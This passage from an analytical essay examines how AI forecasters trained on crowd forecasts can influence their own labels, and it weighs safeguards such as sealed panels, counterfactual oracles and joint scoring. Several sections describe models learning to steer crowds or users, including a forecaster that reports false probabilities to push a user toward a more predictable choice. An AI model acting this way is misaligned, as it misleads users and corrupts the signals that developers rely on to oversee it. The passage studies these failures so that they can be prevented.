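This reassurance only partly applies to crowd labels. A weight of 5% reduces the expected loss against the crowd by almost 10%, so even a small forecaster benefits from more influence. The result also treats each trader as a separate player. If 40 bots with 2% each all run the same model, their combined weight is 80%, and a developer who trains the model on all their results rewards it for their combined performance.

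### Would this require foresight?

To steer a crowd deliberately, a model would have to predict how people will react to its forecast. Current training methods give forecasting models little opportunity to learn this. Training mostly uses questions that have already resolved or prices recorded in advance, so the models don't see how their answers affected anyone. On this view, models have an incentive to steer the crowd but don't act on it.

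Hudson gives four ways in which a model could come to seek influence even if training never directly rewards doing so. It might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, taking into account the forecast's own effect on the label. Selection among models might favor influence, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A model trained only on old data might keep aiming for a good score in situations where it can affect the result. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient-based training.

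Selection is the most convincing of these for today's AI forecasters because it requires no foresight, only that a developer compare released models using labels collected after their release. A model might also carry its goal into new situations, but this is more speculative. A language model trained to match Polymarket prices could in principle learn that moving the price is another way to match it, but it would need to know that its forecast affects the price and have some means of acting on this. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that a model in use can pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

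The objection is therefore strong for a model like Levy's, which was trained on old prices and whose forecasts were not published. It is weaker for a company that releases forecasts every day, trains its model on the crowd's later forecasts and keeps whichever version scores best. Such a company could influence the crowd without anyone intending to.

### Has anyone seen a forecaster do this?

None of the works discussed here reports a real forecasting system that learned to move the crowd forecasts used as its labels. Krueger et al. and Hudson produced this behavior only in simulations they had designed to allow it.

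People respond to badly designed forecasting incentives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had tried to "structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" instead of the chance that each answer was correct. He did this by changing his own forecasts and didn't need to influence anyone else's.

Metaculus had questions about whether a Community Prediction would rise. Under the proposal to count bots in new Community Predictions, a bot that had predicted a rise could have helped cause one by posting a higher forecast on the original question.

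The experiment described earlier, in which a platform publishes a random half of the AI forecasts, could also help detect this behavior. A model that predicts the crowd's forecast without influencing it would score equally well on both halves. A better score on the published half would show influence, but an honest model that people trust would have the same advantage. Stronger evidence would be an advantage that grew with each round of training while the model's accuracy on resolved questions stayed the same.

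## Ways to keep labels independent of the model

Some bot makers already check their bots' forecasts against crowd forecasts. According to Metaculus, the winner of its bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025 improved his bot mostly by reading its answers, but he also compared its forecasts with the Community Prediction on about 35 questions at a time. That comparison is a fair guide only if the people who contributed to the Community Prediction didn't rely on AI forecasts themselves.

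### Recording the label before publication

The easiest safeguard is to save the crowd's forecast just before releasing the model's, then train and score the model on the saved forecast. This prevents any of the model's forecasts from changing its own label.

This removes much of the reward for persuasion. In the previous section, two versions of a model both forecast 30%, but the more persuasive one scored better. When they are scored against forecasts that people made beforehand, both have a loss of 0.05, so the developer has no reason to prefer the persuasive one.

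However, the timing rule does not stop errors from building up over rounds of retraining, because it only keeps the newest model from influencing the labels. In the earlier calculation, each model's training labels were collected before its own forecasts came out, as the rule requires, but the previous model had influenced them, and the error still grew from 0.02 toward 0.10.

The rule is also hard to apply to a bot that forecasts every day, because each day's crowd forecast comes after the bot's forecast from the day before. On a new question, a platform could collect people's forecasts first and admit bots a few days later. AI forecasts posted on that question would then not influence the early labels, though people could still ask a chatbot.

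### Hiding forecasts in both directions

In its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus gave bots the questions from the Quarterly Cup, its tournament for people, before revealing the Community Prediction. Ten paid professionals answered 100 of the bots' questions in a private project. By the second quarter of 2025, bots had two hours to answer each question, and the professionals had two days.

Hiding human forecasts from bots helps a tournament measure the bots' own skill, because a bot that could see the professionals were at 25% could copy them. Keeping the labels independent instead requires hiding the bots' forecasts from the people whose forecasts become labels. For example, if a bot must answer by noon without seeing any human forecast, and its answer of 70% appears on the site at one o'clock, anyone who forecasts that evening can still copy the bot.

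In 2024, Metaculus hid both human and bot forecasts while questions were open. It separated the two less strictly in the Quarterly Cup in early 2025. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, report that it hid the Cup's forecasts from the bots in the bot tournament but entered two of its own bots in the Cup, where they competed like ordinary participants. One finished 25th out of 617. Two accounts among hundreds would hardly change a median, but a label based on all the Cup's participants would not have been purely human.

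Even if a site hides all AI forecasts from its human forecasters, they can still consult AI models privately. Metaculus's professionals could not see the bots' forecasts, but they could use the same kinds of models. Metaculus suggested that better AI tools might be one reason its professionals had improved, although the professionals it asked said that learning to work as a team had helped more.

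### Separate averages and sealed panels

A platform can also publish separate averages for people and bots. This takes almost no effort, and a developer with both numbers can blend them in any proportion. But the human average still includes forecasts from people who consulted a chatbot and from programs that post through ordinary accounts.

A market can't do the same, because all its traders share one price. It would need a second market closed to bots, but people who traded in both would cause prices in one to influence prices in the other.

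A stricter option is a sealed panel, a group of people who agree to forecast without using AI or seeing market prices or other people's forecasts. The panel can be small, because averaging more forecasts doesn't remove the errors people share. In the earlier example of 100 people who share some mistakes, their average had a typical error of 0.091, and the average of ten such people would have a typical error of 0.106.

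The sealed panel doesn't have to answer every question. A developer could randomly assign willing forecasters to the sealed panel or an ordinary one, give both the same sample of questions, and compare their average forecasts. If the difference between the panels varies by about 10 points between questions, roughly 15 questions would usually be enough to detect an average shift of 8 points. Detecting a shift of 2 points would take about 200. The average difference could also serve as a rough correction for questions the sealed panel never saw.

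The main difficulty is checking that people comply. A forecaster working at home can ask a chatbot on her phone, and her answer will look like any other. Organizers could have forecasters work in a supervised room, but the forecasters would still need recent news, and web searches now often return AI-written summaries.

An offline archive might solve part of this problem. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built one to test AI forecasters, using about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026. A similar archive could keep a panel of human forecasters from consulting an AI directly. AI could still influence the panel through the news, since a language model might have written some of the articles and others might quote AI forecasts.

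Sealing also makes each person's forecast less accurate, since AI assistants often help people forecast. It can't remove opinions that panelists have already formed from earlier AI forecasts.

### Withholding some of the model's answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Each time the oracle answers, the system has a small chance of hiding the answer from everyone. If it does, an automated program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before people read the answer.

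The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain anything by manipulating readers. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer. People can still use most of the answers, since the oracle has no advance information about which ones the system will hide.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on the imaginary companies from the previous section, whose profits rise when the oracle forecasts a profit. They trained a small neural network only on hidden answers. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. This difference matters less for the nuclear question, where the forecast probably has little effect on the event.

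For crowd labels, the procedure could work like this.

1. The model forecasts every question in a batch.
2. The developer randomly chooses a tenth of the questions, keeps those forecasts secret and publishes the rest.
3. People forecast all the questions.
4. The developer trains the model on the secret tenth only, with people's forecasts as the labels.

If the model hasn't influenced people's forecasts on the secret questions, w is 0 for the labels that count. In the retraining example, the lasting error would then be 0.02 instead of 0.10. The developer also gets labels within days, instead of having to wait for an outcome as in the original design.

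This approach leaves most labels unused. A tournament with 300 questions would provide only 30 training labels, and users would never see the model's forecasts for those 30 questions. The model would still learn to predict people's forecasts, even when its own information supports a different forecast.

Hidden forecasts are hard to keep secret. If the developer hides the forecast for a nuclear detonation by 2050 but publishes one for 2040, readers can use it to estimate the hidden one, so the developer should hide all forecasts on the topic. A chatbot would also have to refuse to answer the hidden questions when people ask it directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the system that checks its answers. With crowd labels, people do the checking, so this assumption holds only if they haven't seen the oracle's answer.

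Labels also become less independent when forecasters consult other companies' chatbots. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against a similar practice, putting a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. In it, two models each contribute 40% of the crowd label and add an error of 0.02 in training. Suppose that when people can't see one model's forecast, they give its 40% weight to their own opinion.

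| Which developers withhold forecasts | Lasting error, first model | Lasting error, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Only the first | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Both, on different questions | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Both, on the same questions | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Hiding one model's forecasts from the people whose forecasts are used as labels helps both models, even if the other developer doesn't do the same. The benefit would be smaller if those people then relied more on the other model's forecasts, which seems likely.

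*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version of the oracle in which answers are hidden only inside the model it uses for planning, so users can read every answer. For crowd labels, the oracle would have to predict what people would say without AI forecasts. It can't learn this from ordinary labels if nobody knows how much AI has influenced those labels.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a list of answers considered safe. Similarly, a forecasting model could publish only a probability rounded to the nearest 10%, with no explanation. This would prevent it from influencing people through persuasive writing or selective evidence. But people could still adopt the number, and they would find the model's mistakes harder to spot without an explanation.

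### Adding real outcomes to the training labels

A developer can also accept some AI influence and limit the damage by mixing in outcomes from resolved questions. Let s be the share of training labels that are outcomes. If the model has the same bias on every question, the error that it passes on to the next model is multiplied by (1 − s)·w instead of w:

next d = (1 − s)·w·d + e

The error stops growing at

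d = e / [1 − (1 − s)·w]

With s at 0.25, w at 0.8 and e at 0.02, the error is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, half the error without outcomes. The calculation assumes that people's own forecasts are right on average. The last column of the table shows the results if people's forecasts would be 5 points too high even without AI.

| Share of outcomes | Lasting error if people are right | Lasting error if people are 5 points too high |
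|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Outcomes reduce both kinds of error, and the first few help the most. Single outcomes are noisy, though, so if a developer with few outcomes gave each one more weight, the model would learn more from chance.

Developers can use past outcomes as labels instead of waiting for new ones. Wang and colleagues wrote 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026, recorded what had happened since, and allowed AI forecasters to search only material from before that date. Their search tool also blocked pages from known prediction-market sites so that the forecasters couldn't look up a price.

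This method works only for events after the model's training data ends, because that data may contain the outcomes of earlier events. A recent model can therefore be trained this way only on events from the past few months.

Those outcomes help with forecasts for 2050 only if the model has the same bias on short-term and long-term questions, and a model can use a question's closing date to distinguish the two. If it learned to forecast accurately for next month but copy the crowd's forecasts for 2050, its long-term error would stay at 0.10 even though it scored well on resolved questions.

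A developer could partly test this by training a model on questions that resolve in one month and checking its accuracy on questions that resolve in three. If the benefit had faded at three months, she would have little reason to expect any at 25 years. If it hadn't, extending the result to 25 years would still be a guess.

### Scoring forecasters jointly

Other proposals change how forecasters earn their scores. Hudson suggests scoring at least two forecasters together and giving each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. These adjusted scores add up to zero.

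In the previous section's example, a single forecaster gained by reporting a 20% chance of success for the better of two actions instead of the true 50%, because this led the user to choose the worse but more predictable action.

If there is also an honest forecaster, and the user believes the more favorable forecast for each action, the honest forecast of 50% leads the user to the better action despite the lie. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.916, which is 0.223 lower than the honest one's −0.693. Even if the dishonest forecaster could steer the user to the more predictable action, both forecasters would find that action equally easy to predict, and the difference between their scores would be zero.

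Hudson proves that under this arrangement the user gets the best action and an honest forecast for it. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In his simulation, joint scoring kept the networks' accuracy rising across all eight actions. It also reduced steering that networks had already learned, and one version reduced it faster than removing the effect of forecasts on the user's choice did.

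However, joint scoring relies on outcomes, and it could do harm with crowd labels. In Hudson's setting, making an event more predictable helps both forecasters equally, but with a crowd label, a forecaster that pulls the crowd toward its own forecast helps itself and hurts its rival.

Suppose people would say 50% on their own, and one forecaster correctly reports 50%. The other reports 90% and has an influence weight of 0.6, so the crowd label becomes 74%. The false forecast misses the label by 16 points and the accurate one by 24, so the false forecast wins under joint scoring. If the forecasters were scored separately, the influential one would do better by reporting 50%, which would match the label exactly. Joint scoring rewards a false forecast like this whenever one forecaster has more than half the weight and its rival has correctly guessed what people would say on their own.

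Chan considers giving a constant reward and subtracting a penalty that grows with the forecast's expected distance from the true probability. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, because the report affects only the penalty. But setting the penalty requires a rough estimate of the true probability, and for a question about 2050 this again requires an independent label.

### Paying people to predict one another

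Careless crowd forecasts are less useful as labels, and rewards based on outcomes can't motivate care on questions that won't resolve for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divided forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median. In a randomized experiment, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group with no accuracy incentive.

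In a second study, the method ranked 13 US government policies by their expected effect on Covid-19 deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given policy, so the ranking can't be scored against actual outcomes.

The method works if people expect the other group to try hard. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could win by all saying 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, the others have to do it too.

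A chatbot makes the quick answer much more tempting. Suppose the people in one group would say 20% on their own, but they give a chatbot's answer of 40% a weight of 0.8, making their median 36%. A careful forecaster in the other group who thinks the chatbot is wrong still does best by reporting 36%, because she is scored against that median. Reporting her own 20% would add a penalty of 0.0256. Physically separating the groups would not solve this problem.

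Shared tools also weaken the method's protection for rare information. A forecaster who has found an obscure article might ignore it in her forecast if she expects the other group to miss it. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If all 50 rely on the same AI-written summary and it omits the article, they will probably all miss it.

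*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that needs neither an outcome nor separate groups. People give forecasts one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns more the further they moved the forecast toward the final one.

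The final forecast stands in for the outcome because the person who makes it has seen everyone's contribution. An early forecaster might try to mislead that person, but the information that later people add will drown out her influence. If k people contribute independent information after her, the final forecast that she should expect differs from her honest belief by at most

¼ · [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] · (1 − δ)^k

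Here δ is the least that any person's information can reveal about the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is the lowest probability of anyone receiving a particular piece of information. If both are 0.1, it takes 52 later forecasters to bring the limit below one percentage point.

The formula requires each person's information to be independent of the others' once the answer is known. If all 52 people get their information from one chatbot, they contribute one piece of information instead of 52. With k at 1, the limit is 2.0, or 200 percentage points, which is too high to have any effect. Forecasters who expect the last person to consult the chatbot would benefit from reporting its answer from the start.

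Srinivasan and colleagues also consider running two markets, scoring each against the other, and preventing anyone from seeing both. They prefer a single market, because two prices would each contain only half the information. Separating the markets would stop people from copying a forecast in the other market, but people in both could still ask the same chatbot. Srinivasan and colleagues leave tests with real forecasters to future work, so nobody knows yet how well either version would perform.

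### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A developer can also test a model without using any crowd forecast. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models gave compatible probabilities for logically related events. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens.

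One measure of a model's inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. A model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite loses about 0.01 units per unit of market size. OpenAI's o1-mini did at least this badly on 58% of pairs of opposite questions from forecasting websites.

More consistent models were usually more accurate. The check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The simpler check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that did better on the check tended to be less accurate. Part of the relationship exists because better models do better at most tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 on the website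 questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

Consistency checks can be applied immediately, however far away a question's resolution date is, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028. They are a poor training target, though, because a model that answers 50% to everything passes several of them. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, the model became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

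A coherent model can also be wrong about the world. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear detonation by 2050 is 20%, or about 1% a year, and retraining has pushed a model to 30%, or about 1.5% a year. The model gives an 18% chance by 2040 and, if nothing has happened by then, a 14% chance in the following ten years. Together these give about 30%, so the forecasts are consistent with each other even though they are all too high.

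The checks might still catch some errors caused by the feedback loop. A famous question probably attracts more AI forecasts and more readers than an obscure one, so its label may contain more accumulated error. If retraining raised the model's forecast for the famous 2050 question to 30% but barely changed its forecasts for related obscure questions, the probabilities would no longer be consistent. Nobody has tested this, and a model that applied the same bias to all of these questions would pass the checks.

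### Which routes each safeguard closes

AI forecasts can reach a crowd label through bots that trade, bots that post, and people who consult a model privately.

| Safeguard | Trading | Posting | Private consultation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the label before publication | Keeps out the new model only | Keeps out the new model only | Keeps out the new model only | Older and rival models still influence the label |
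| Hiding AI forecasts from people | Open | Closed | Open | People can ask a chatbot |
| Separate human and bot averages | Open | Closed for registered bots | Open | A market has only one price |
| Sealed human panel | Closed | Closed | Closed if panelists comply | Compliance is hard to check |
| Withholding some of the model's forecasts | Closed for that model if it doesn't trade on them | Closed for that model | Closed only if the model refuses hidden questions | Rival models may give similar answers |
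| Adding real outcomes | Open, but less damaging | Open, but less damaging | Open, but less damaging | Long-term questions may have a different bias |
| Joint scoring | Open | Open | Open | Can reward influence when the label is a crowd forecast |
| Reciprocal scoring in closed groups | Closed | Closed | Open | Both groups may ask the same model |
| Self-resolving market | Open | Open | Open | Needs independent information from each person |
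| Consistency checks | No crowd label | No crowd label | No crowd label | A coherent but wrong model passes |
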